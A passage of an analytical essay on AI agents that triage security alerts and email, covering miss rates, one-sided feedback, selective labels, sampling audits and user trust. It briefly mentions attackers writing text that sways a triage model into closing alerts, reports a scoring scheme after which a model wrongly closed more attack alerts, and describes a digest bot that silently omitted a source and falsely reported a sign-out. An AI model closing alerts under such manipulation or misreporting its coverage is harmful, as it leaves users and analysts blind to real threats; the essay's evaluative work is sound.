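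The ALERT-BENCH results support a stricter standard, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work elsewhere. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for failed web requests, and neither rule fired on a single harmless alert in the sample. Anyone who knew this could have escalated only the alerts from those two rules and caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA on both counts.

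The agents had no such history, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. But simple lookups also do well on a larger set of alerts from the same family of recordings. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, classified those alerts only by how often earlier alerts of the same kind had been malicious. This method caught 87.6% of the attack alerts, and 96.7% of the alerts it flagged were real attacks.

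AIDA's instructions also suit this attack. They tell the Strategist that the alert is often the only sign of a scan. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. AIDA did much worse on the rarer stages of the attack, missing four of the five alerts about scans of network services and attempts to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to give a precise miss rate, but they are the ones most like the owner's unfamiliar messages.

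AIDA performed similarly overall on a second, smaller recorded attack, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts and raising two false alarms. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed to dismiss it. Their independent review couldn't correct the bad search because they saw only the same incomplete records.

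Under the stricter standard, an agent may also escalate a larger share of items in an inbox than it did here. Three rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts, most of them about successful logins and ordinary encrypted connections, so there was plenty of evidence for dismissing them. The owner's unfamiliar messages lack comparable evidence. If a hundred arrive in a day and the agent may dismiss only those it can show to be harmless, it could send her most of them.

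GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be less likely to stop when a search finds nothing. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on longer security investigations. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions, usually after a few failed attempts, and GPT-5 gave up on 0.4%. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also did well at classifying 135 alerts as real or false, but each alert came with the network recording needed to judge it. The agents in ALERT-BENCH failed largely because they did not find such evidence.

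A newer or larger model won't necessarily follow the standard. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open-weight models on the smaller set of alerts. Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attack alerts. Gemma4 31B missed none, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless.

### Attacks found within ten false alarms a day

An agent can also err towards escalation when evidence is thin. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cases based on real incident patterns. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) and escalated 85 of 319 false alarms (26.6%). The researchers estimate that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and clear 70–80% of false alarms.

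For alerts about malicious files running on a machine, where the logs contained little evidence, the agent still caught 96.3% of attacks but dismissed fewer than half of the false alarms. It treated missing evidence as a reason not to dismiss an alert, whereas GPT-4.1 in ALERT-BENCH treated it as a sign that the alert was harmless.

At these error rates, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the escalated alerts in daily use, where attacks are far rarer than in the test, in which they were 60% of cases. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day and 1% come from attacks. The agent would escalate 97 of the 100 attack alerts, along with about 2,600 harmless ones. If the analysts have time to review only 300 of these and pick them at random, they would see about 11 of the 100 attack alerts.

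Canale, whose tests on unfamiliar malware came up earlier, therefore measures recall within an alert budget. The method sorts the alerts by score and goes down the list until it has passed a fixed number of false alarms per day, B, which Canale sets at 10. Recall within the budget, written R@B, is the share of all attacks found by that point.

In a simulated company with 200 employees and 26 types of attack, simple rules that match known bad patterns detected 73% of the attacks, but they raised 4,640 false alarms a day and found nothing within the budget of ten. Another method combined weak signals about the same person or machine and gave less weight to rules that fire often. It detected fewer attacks in total, 62%, but found 49% within the budget.

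When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one of the better systems found within a fixed attention budget fell from 62% to 32%. There was ten times as much harmless activity for each attack.

Canale counts only false alarms against the budget. The same measure would suit the owner's agent if the budget counted every message the owner opens, since each one takes her time. The useful figure for her is the share of important messages among the first twenty on the list. An agent could report that it recognises 97% of important mail and still do badly on this measure.

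### What the model removes along with the false alarms

Canale then put a language model between the detection system and the analysts, where it could close any alert it classified as harmless. The detection system had detected 39 of 73 attacks and was raising 32.7 false alarms a day.

| Model | False alarms a day | Detected attacks left with no alert, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
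| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, which would help analysts worn down by them. But they hid about a third or more of the attacks that the company had already detected. An attacker can also write text that sways the model towards closing an alert.

Canale counts an attack as lost only if the model closes every alert about it. One attack often sets off several alerts, so analysts may still find the attack after the model wrongly closes one. The owner has less of this protection, since nothing else in her inbox refers to the note about her uncle's house.

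His recommended system uses a fixed policy to limit which alerts the model can close. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model receives only the rest, and it may close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. The system also uses better detection rules and links signals about connected people, machines and accounts.

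Over three simulated two-day periods, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output, so only 25 depended on the model, which dismissed none of them. Analysts therefore saw 61% of all attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day instead of 17.8. In three new simulations, they saw 57%, and the model dismissed four attacks.

The system did far worse on unfamiliar attacks. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types only after he had tuned the detection rules. The system found 14 of the 81 attacks of these types (17%), compared with 113 of the 128 attacks (88%) of the types he had tuned the rules on. The main cause was that most of the new attacks produced signals too weak to become alerts, so they never reached the policy or the model.

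A fixed policy can protect only items that an earlier step scores as risky. For example, a rule against filing anything from a court or a bank would not protect the note about the uncle's house.

The requirement for high confidence is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Canale trained a small model to triage alerts using examples that all stated a confidence of 0.9. The model then reported 0.9 for every answer, so the requirement did not block any of them.

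He trained the model further by trial and error, using a scoring system. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to an analyst and nothing for sending a false alarm. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p. Closing an alert therefore scores higher on average when p is below 40%.

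By the formula for the escalation threshold, this scoring treats a missed attack as only 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Before the extra training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Canale can't show that the scoring caused the change. A heavier penalty for closing alerts about real attacks gave mixed results, so setting the penalty correctly may not be enough.

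### Results from live deployments

Microsoft sells an agent that reads the emails employees report as suspicious and closes the ones it judges harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that Microsoft internally measured the agent's precision and recall at about 80%, so the agent recognises roughly four in five malicious emails. In a random sample of 93 reported emails, 11 were malicious. At those rates, about 120 of every 1,000 reported emails would be malicious, and the agent would close about 24 of them.

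Letting an agent dismiss alerts on its own may be no worse than leaving them all to analysts. Bono, who works at Microsoft, had 167 security analysts sort reported emails with or without an AI agent. Those without it found 79% of the malicious emails. When he assumed an agent that was 80% accurate and closed emails on its own, the agent and the analysts together found 70%. The difference was not statistically significant after he adjusted for the analysts' experience.

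Bono also tested whether analysts would catch the agent's wrong dismissals. He attached a false verdict of "harmless", with a plausible explanation, to malicious emails. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. He concludes that there is little point in having people check what the agent dismisses. The same figures also support having people check some dismissed emails without seeing the verdict.

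Google's agent investigates an alert for about a minute on average and gives a verdict with a confidence level, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. It ends the investigation early if it first assesses the alert as low risk. This saves time on obvious junk, but some dismissals rest on less evidence than any escalation. Tsegai and colleagues set out to reverse this imbalance.

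Google Cloud says its triage agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and that customers can use it to automate closing them. When it released a public preview, the company said it judges the agent by "verdict alignment", which compares the agent's verdict with a human expert's on the same alert. When attacks are rare, the agent can miss them and still have high overall agreement with the expert, so a customer would need to know how often the two agree on the attacks alone.

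The security company Sophos has published the most informative figures from live use. Its system, a trained classifier rather than a language model, predicts how analysts will handle an alert from how they recently handled similar ones. Turcotte and colleagues report that it processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them. Analysts who checked a sample of the closed alerts put its miss rate at 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two of the misses, the same incident also set off other alerts that the system passed on.

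Automatic dismissal can work well at scale when there is a long record of human decisions on similar items. Average performance is weaker evidence of how well it handles alerts with no such record. In six months of Sophos data, 1,756 of the 4,002 kinds of alert made up 0.2% of the volume. The system could miss every attack among these rare alerts and its overall miss rate would hardly change.

Turcotte and colleagues also tested DeepCASE, an older system that declines to score an alert when its confidence is low or it finds no similar group of earlier alerts. On recordings from the test networks, it declined to score 8,558 of 127,152 alerts on average. About three quarters of those, 6,389, were malicious, so dismissing all the unscored alerts would have hidden thousands of attack alerts. The malicious share would be different on a real network, and probably much lower in an inbox, where new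 kinds of message are often just marketing.

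## How mistakes among set-aside items are discovered

Sophos could estimate how often its system wrongly closed an alert because analysts checked a sample of the closed ones. The business owner has no analysts. Her agent gets feedback when it shows her the photography survey and she dismisses it, but it gets none when it files away the court letter, because she doesn't know the letter exists.

The agent gets one-sided feedback because it learns whether it was right only about the items it showed to someone. If it counts every uncorrected decision as correct, it will record a success even when it wrongly filed away a court letter that the user never saw.

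*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) considers spam filters whose users never check the spam folder, and warns that the missing feedback can "cripple" simple learners that change only after a mistake. A triage agent that learns this way is corrected when it interrupts the user unnecessarily but never when it misses something important, so every correction makes it show the user less.

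### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. A learner is given apples one at a time and either tastes or rejects each. It finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Tasting a bad apple and rejecting a good one are both mistakes. For a triage agent, tasting an apple corresponds to escalating an item.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows how much the missing feedback matters. Applied to an inbox, the example is that only one kind of sender matters and the agent doesn't know which. With full feedback, the agent could demote everything, learn from its first miss which sender matters, and make only one mistake. Under apple tasting, the agent learns nothing from its first miss, and the sender may write many more times. The best achievable number of mistakes then grows with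 the square root of the number of items. If instead every kind of sender matters except one, the agent can escalate everything and identify the exception from its first unneeded interruption. An inbox full of strangers is much closer to the case where only one kind of sender matters.

Long and colleagues also showed how to convert an ordinary learner into one that copes with this feedback. Suppose that over T items the ordinary learner, with full feedback, would make at most M₊ unneeded escalations and M₋ misses. According to Raman and colleagues, the converted learner makes at most this many mistakes on average:

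M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

A rough calculation shows where the second term comes from. If the agent escalates a random share q of the items it would otherwise demote, it adds at most qT unneeded escalations. It discovers each miss with probability q, so it makes about 1/q misses for each one it learns from, or about M₋/q in all. The sum qT + M₋/q is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

The owner gets ten unfamiliar messages a day, or 3,650 a year. If the agent has five such lessons to learn, the best q is 3.7%, which means two or three extra escalations a week. This assumes that a miss and an unnecessary interruption are equally bad. If a miss loses her 100 minutes and an interruption loses her 1, the best q is ten times as high, 37%, because it grows with the square root of the ratio of the two losses. The extra escalations and the misses would then take about 2,700 minutes of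 her time a year, compared with 3,650 if the agent escalated everything.

Showing her more than a third of the messages the agent would otherwise demote is a lot. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which each important kind of sender keeps writing until the agent notices, so a real inbox would usually need a smaller share. Over four years with the same five lessons, the share would halve.

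Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved that the learner doesn't have to choose at random, though their bound on its mistakes is somewhat higher. An email agent has a separate reason to choose at random, since spammers could learn a fixed schedule. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose which item to judge next, as a company chooses which applicants to interview. As the number of items grows, mistakes can then stay constant, grow at most logarithmically, grow roughly with the square root, or grow proportionally, depending on the problem. When a single unknown kind of sender matters, their conditions still give roughly square-root growth, so an agent would gain little from choosing the order of its digest in the hardest case.

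Random tasting may also be wasteful. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* found that the apple-tasting conversion collects more verdicts than necessary, and that requesting verdicts mainly on borderline items works better. This approach would suit the photography survey but miss the court letter, which scored 0.9 for "ignore". One of the two algorithms in *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* puts a confidence range around each prediction and uses it to decide when to accept an item. The range is usually wide when the learner has seen few similar items, so this algorithm might catch the letter if the agent's features distinguish a court letter from a receipt.

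### Four months of rising accuracy

Suppose the owner starts importing materials, and customs brokers begin sending her notices. One in five needs an answer within days, and the rest are routine. The agent also sorts 300 other unfamiliar messages a month and makes 30 mistakes with them, all unneeded escalations that she dismisses. In January it escalates every notice from the brokers. Because four in five were routine, an agent that aims for accuracy demotes all the brokers' notices from February on.

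| Month | Brokers' notices | Important notices missed | Accuracy the agent reports | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 0 | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| February | 40 | 8 | 91.2% | 88.8% |
| March | 80 | 16 | 92.1% | 87.9% |
| April | 160 | 32 | 93.5% | 86.5% |

Reported accuracy rises every month while the misses double, because a growing share of the agent's decisions are demotions that she has no chance to correct. True accuracy is also higher in April than in January, because a missed notice and a needless interruption count equally. If each miss takes 100 minutes of her time, she loses 46 minutes to the agent's mistakes in January and 3,230 in April.

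Retraining on her verdicts would not help. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow, even if the cases never change. The same can happen in an inbox. Suppose that nine in ten messages come from strangers, one in ten from known contacts, and all of them matter. The model has a single weight for "known contact", which cannot go below zero, and zero is the best value. If the weight starts above zero, the model shows her only messages from contacts. She confirms that every one was important, and retraining raises the weight to its maximum.

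Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected cases in the training data. They assign each case a range for the probability that it was positive, and train the model for the worst value in that range. In a lending experiment, this performed almost as well as a model trained on every outcome. An email agent could similarly record a demoted message as having a 0–10% chance of mattering, rather than as unimportant. For a new kind of sender, though, someone has to look at a few messages before the agent has any basis for the range.

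### Bail decisions and biopsies

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same gap in the courts. We can find out whether a defendant returns for his court appearance only if the judge releases him on bail. Researchers who want to know whether a program predicts better than judges therefore have outcomes only for the defendants whom judges chose to release, and those defendants are not typical.

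Its proposed remedy, contraction, relies on differences in leniency among judges. The evaluator starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released. The program then picks the riskiest of them to detain until it releases as few people as a stricter judge does, and the evaluator compares how many of the rest failed to appear with how many of the stricter judge's releases did. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same differences to train models, since a case that has no label under one decision-maker might have received one under another.

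The owner can deliberately make the agent lenient at first. If it escalates every unfamiliar message for its first month, and she reads 10 a day at 1 minute each, she will have judged about 300 messages by the end. She can then test any stricter setting on those messages before she turns it on.

In medicine this problem is called verification bias. Patients with an abnormal test result usually go on to have the definitive examination, while most patients with a normal result do not. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

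Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. Those biopsies found five cancers, so all the people with normal scans probably had about 50 in total. People with abnormal scans probably had about 67. The scan therefore found only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

When misses are rare, a single case can change the corrected figure a lot. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the figure would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. In a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the definitive test, Cronin and Vickers found that the corrected result was about as precise as one from a study of 100 people.

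*Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level* (Coltman, Crawford and colleagues, 2004) reports on 2,950 men in a large trial who had biopsies after seven years of normal blood tests and physical examinations. The biopsies found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%. Only 67 of the cancers, in 2.3% of the men, were high-grade, and many other prostate cancers grow too slowly to do harm. The blood test missed about one man in seven if every cancer counts as a miss, but one in 44 if only high-grade cancers count. The owner also has to decide what counts as a miss before she checks her agent.

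AI tools inherit the problem from their data. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that verification bias was the most common bias in the studies it covered. It warns that AI models trained and tested on patients who had surgery probably look better than they would on the patients doctors triage.

### Auditing 300 demoted messages

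The most direct remedy is an audit, in which the owner reads a random sample of the messages the agent demoted. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If it has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. By the same formula, if a sample of 300 demoted messages contains nothing important, the share of all demoted messages that matter is probably no more than 1%.

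In the earlier example, 1% was also the chance of importance at which escalating and demoting had the same expected loss. A sample of 300 with no important items is therefore just enough to justify demoting over escalating, but other comparisons require reading far more items.

| What she wants to establish | Share of demoted messages that may matter | Clean messages needed | Time at 1 minute each |
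|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion is better than escalation | 1% | 300 | 5 hours |
| Demotion is better than a quarantine she always reviews | 0.22% | 1,350 | 22.5 hours |
| At most one demoted message in 10,000 matters | 0.01% | 30,000 | 500 hours |

Skimming at twelve seconds a message would cut the review from five hours to one, but she would overlook more important messages. If she missed 30% of them, as people did in the searches for rare targets, finding none in a sample of 300 would rule out only rates above 1.4%. She would need to skim about 430 messages to rule out rates above 1%.

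A better arrangement is for the agent to add one randomly chosen demoted message to her ordinary list each day. She spends about a minute reading it with her usual care, and she doesn't see the agent's verdict, since a false "harmless" misled many of Bono's analysts. She can also still act on the message if it matters. But checking 300 messages this way takes ten months, and by then the agent may be running on a different model or she may be getting different mail.

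The 1% is an upper limit, and using it as the best estimate can lead to poor decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point about any event that could happen but has not been seen yet. It also warns that "noninformative" priors, starting assumptions meant to favour no particular answer, can lead to conflicting decisions. After 300 clean messages, the owner's average estimate is 0.33% if she started by treating every rate as equally likely, so the agent should quarantine such messages, but 0.17% if she started from the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, so the agent should demote them. The article recommends using whatever one actually knows, which here could include how many unfamiliar messages mattered in the agent's first month.

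An audit of this size cannot rule out rare disasters. Suppose one demoted message in 1,000 loses her 10,000 minutes, or about a month of full-time work. That adds an average of 10 minutes to the loss from each demotion, ten times the loss from an interruption. A random sample of 300 would miss all such messages about 74% of the time. Sampling can show how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, but a rule about deadlines and payments protects her from a missed summons better than any practical audit.

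### Sampling more of the unfamiliar messages

A purely random sample mostly contains junk that nobody doubted. Suppose the agent demotes 5,400 messages a month, 300 of them unfamiliar. Suppose also that 5% of the unfamiliar ones and 0.1% of the rest are important. The table compares two ways to spend 300 minutes of reading. The limits are the highest plausible shares of important messages if the sample contained no important ones.

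| Sample | Important messages she can expect to find | Limit for unfamiliar messages | Limit for familiar messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random (about 17 unfamiliar) | 1.1 | 16% | 1.1% |
| 200 unfamiliar and 100 familiar | 10.1 | 1.5% | 3% |

With the weighted sample, she finds about nine times as many important messages and learns much more about the unfamiliar ones. To estimate the total number of misses, she must weight each find by the number of messages it represents, which is 1.5 for the 200 unfamiliar messages sampled and 51 for the 100 familiar ones. A single find in the familiar group would therefore change the estimated total greatly, as one extra cancer did in Cronin and Vickers's example.

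She should still keep the familiar group, because the weighting relies on the agent to identify which messages are unfamiliar. If the agent has mistaken the court letter for a receipt, the letter is in the familiar group.

### Second letters and searchable logs

An agent can learn of some misses without an audit. A court writes again, a customer complains, or a patient sent home by a clinic is diagnosed a month later. The agent should then find the item it originally set aside and record it as a miss. Otherwise it learns only that the follow-up mattered.

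These outcomes take none of the owner's attention, but they are late and incomplete. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), which trains models on records of their own choices, lists among its limitations that real feedback is delayed, biased towards some errors, and wrong to an unknown extent. In an inbox, feedback is biased towards mistakes about messages whose senders follow up.

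A lack of later trouble is sometimes reasonable evidence that an item was safe to set aside. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of an embolism. That works fairly well for a condition that tends to become apparent. But the stranger who wrote about the uncle's house may give up, and the owner would notice nothing unusual.

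An audit can show roughly how many mistakes there are for each complaint. If sampling suggests that the agent demoted about 40 important messages in a year, and ten of those senders got in touch again, then roughly one mistake in four is discovered without an audit. Two complaints in a month would then suggest about eight mistakes.

A searchable log is of little use for finding the first miss, because the owner has to suspect something before she searches. It is much more useful for finding related misses afterwards. If a customs broker calls in April to ask why the owner never replied, she can search for "customs" and find the other 55 notices she needed to see. This only works if the log keeps the messages themselves for longer than the 15 or 30 days after which Microsoft's quarantine deletes them.

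### Messages the agent never read

Sampling and searching work only if the agent processed the message. *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest* (Cross, October 2026) shows how that can fail. Geoff Cox, an engineering leader in Seattle, has an AI bot that reads messages from his children's schools and writes a daily digest. The schools also use an app called TalkingPoints, whose messages never reach email. On October 10, the bot left TalkingPoints out of its weekly digest without noting the omission.

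Nobody had demoted those messages, so they would not appear in any sample of demoted items. Cox then made the bot check the app on every run and put a warning at the top of the digest if it could not. That rule failed five days later, when the bot wrongly reported that TalkingPoints had signed it out. The bot now confirms a sign-out by trying to open a page that only a signed-in user can reach.

The bot also sends nothing when there is nothing new. This saves the reader's attention, but it makes a quiet day look the same as a broken connection, and in early October the bot did lose its ability to send through Gmail. A short line such as "42 messages read from three sources, none for you" would distinguish the two and take only seconds to read.

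### What the first verdict is worth

Escalating the first message of a new kind can be worthwhile even if the message itself turns out not to matter, because the owner's verdict can also settle how the agent should treat later ones. The agent loses that benefit if it demotes the first message. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) studies this choice for lenders and employers, who see how an applicant turns out only if they accept him.

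Suppose a new sender will write 100 times, with a 0.5% chance that all of the messages matter and a 99.5% chance that none do. On its own, the first message does not justify an interruption, because demoting it has an expected loss of 0.5 minutes and escalating it takes 1 minute. The comparison is very different over all 100 messages.

| Policy for the 100 messages | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Demote all of them | 50 minutes |
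| Escalate the first, then follow her verdict | 1.5 minutes |
| Quarantine the first, which she reviews before the second arrives | 0.7 minutes |
| Quarantine the first five, which she then reviews together | 1.7 minutes |

If the user reviews quarantined items promptly, the agent learns the same thing as it would from escalating them, with less effort. When messages arrive quickly or the quarantine folder goes unread, the agent learns more from escalation.

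The benefit of showing her a sender's first message depends on how often the sender will write again. If 100 more messages are coming, showing her the first is worthwhile even if the chance that they matter is only slightly above 0.01%. If the sender is a court that writes twice in ten years, her verdict will hardly help the agent later, so the agent should show her the letter only if the letter itself justifies it. The agent can learn the most from her verdicts on marketers, who write constantly, but marketers can make each campaign look new, so these escalations need to count towards the agent's daily cap.

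One verdict is also enough only when all of a sender's messages matter or none do. The customs brokers' notices are mixed. There is an 80% chance that she would dismiss the first one, and a one in three chance that she would dismiss all of the first five. The agent would have to show her 14 notices to have a 95% chance of including one that matters. If it demotes the rest after five dismissals, it may never receive the verdict that would correct its mistake.

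## How users come to trust or distrust each policy

The owner sees her agent's unneeded interruptions but few of the important items it misses, so her trust depends on which kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how many.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance warrants. For the owner, this would mean leaving newsletters and receipts to the agent, which has a long record with them, while watching what it does with letters from strangers. If she trusted it equally with all her mail, she would rely on it too little for the 190 familiar messages or too much for the other ten.

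### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people trust a warning system in two ways. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alarm. Reliance, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines it, is accepting the lack of an alarm as accurate. The owner complies when she opens a message the agent has escalated, and she relies on the agent when she leaves the rest of her mail unread. A researcher can observe both behaviours without asking how she feels about the agent.

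Meyer also argues in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* that people's compliance should depend on how often an alarm is genuine, and their reliance on how often silence is justified.

How often a triage agent is right can mislead its owner unless she also considers how much harm each mistake does. If 5% of unfamiliar messages matter, an agent that demotes them all is right 95% of the time and one that escalates them all is right 5% of the time, yet the first does her more harm.

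### An experiment with two faulty alarms

False alarms should make people comply less, and misses should make them rely less. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects stay separate. (A journal published the study in 2007.)

Thirty-two students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in place, and they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, pressing a key when it left its safe range. The gauge left that range in half of the 80 trials, which each lasted 30 seconds. One group had no help, and three groups had an automated voice that announced failures.

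One voice was always right, and the other two were each right in 60% of trials. One of those two caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| Automated aid | Seconds to report a failure | Seconds when the aid correctly raised an alarm | Skill at telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
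|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | – | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 0.88 | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.04 |

Students whose warning aid missed most failures still reacted at full speed when it did raise an alarm. Students whose aid raised false alarms took about four times as long to react to a true one, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

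The false alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so its users didn't need to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. But they tracked the target worse during these silences than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once and find it annoying, so they may conclude that the aid is generally unreliable.

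Each group had only about eight students, and both faulty aids were poor. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that an aid can be worse than no aid when its reliability falls below roughly 70–75%.

The more important difference from an inbox is that the screen showed students after every trial whether they had answered correctly, so they learned of a missed failure within half a minute. An inbox's owner may never learn that the agent missed something, so the experiment probably overstates how much misses would reduce her reliance on it.

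### Where later studies disagree

The best evidence that people can keep responding to alerts despite frequent false alarms comes from air traffic controllers. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts about aircraft on conflicting courses. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them.

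The controllers had often responded before the alert sounded because they could see the aircraft themselves, whereas the owner can't see a court letter until her agent shows it to her. About half of the controllers' alerts were true, but only one in 20 of her unfamiliar messages is important, so I don't expect her to be as patient.

Laboratory results also vary. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, pilots complied less as false alerts became more common but did better at their other task, whereas Dixon's students did worse at theirs. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored warnings from a system once it raised false alarms, whether its reliability was high or low. It also cites driving studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate.

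How obvious a mistake is may affect trust more than whether it is a miss or a false alarm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most of the studies that found false alarms worse used difficult tasks, in which people could not always tell that the system had missed something. It cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally when they were easy to spot. A summons filed among newsletters would be an easy miss to spot.

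The same paper describes a fault-detection study in which a system sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a healthy part instead. The two mistakes did more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. An inbox agent would make the same pair of mistakes if it interrupted the owner with the furniture dealer's letter on the day it filed away the summons.

Misses by AI agents can also lower trust. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), 150 participants had agents with access to information they had labelled as sensitive, and the agents failed to warn 56 of them about it. A missed warning was associated with trust 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale. Only three people in the study received an unneeded warning, too few to tell which mistake was worse.

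### What each policy lets the owner see

The owner gets about 300 unfamiliar messages a month, and about 15 of them (5%) matter. The table uses the earlier losses of 1 minute for an interruption, 100 minutes for a miss, and 0.2 minutes plus a 10-minute delay for a quarantined item. It also assumes that she eventually learns of one in four misses, too late to reduce the loss.

| Policy | Mistakes she sees | Misses she never hears about | Minutes lost |
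|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 285 unneeded interruptions | 0 | 300 |
| Quarantine, always reviewed | 15 important messages delayed | 0 | 210 |
| Quarantine, half reviewed | About 2 misses, and 7 or 8 delays | About 6 | 855 |
| Demote everything | About 4 misses | About 11 | 1,500 |

Demotion shows her about one seventieth as many mistakes as escalation and loses her five times as much time.

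When an agent escalates unfamiliar messages, the user can easily come to distrust it more than its error rate warrants. If missing an important message is 100 times as bad as interrupting her needlessly, the agent is right to interrupt her even when 98 of every 100 such messages are worthless, but few people would call that a good agent. In the laboratory studies, people complied less after false alarms. She might react similarly to escalated mail, but that is an inference, and the results from air traffic control weaken it.

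If she reacts this way, escalation loses much of its value. When she ignores one escalated message in ten, her average loss per message rises from 1 minute to 1.4. When she ignores half, it rises to 3 minutes, more than four times the loss from a quarantine folder she always reviews. She might also start checking the rest of her inbox, as Dixon's students kept checking the gauge. Unlike the students, she might find something, but the checking would use up the time the agent was meant to save.

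With demotion, her trust may grow without evidence. The more often misses come to light, the more a quiet month should reassure her. If each of the 15 misses has a 25% chance of reaching her, she would hear of none only about 1% of the time, so a quiet month is good evidence that the agent isn't missing that many. If the chance is 2%, she would hear of none 74% of the time, so a quiet month is almost no evidence. She doesn't know which chance applies, because she can't count the senders who gave up. This argument is also an inference from the arithmetic of one-sided feedback, not from observations of inbox users.

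Quarantine lets her correct both errors if she keeps checking the folder, but research on automation gives reason to doubt that she will. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews evidence that people monitor a system less effectively when they trust it more, and that complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. Complacency affects experts as well as novices. These studies covered other kinds of automation, so applying them to a quarantine folder is again an inference, though the surveys of spam-folder habits are consistent with it. As the agent improves, she will find fewer items worth rescuing and may stop checking sooner.

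### How beliefs change after feedback

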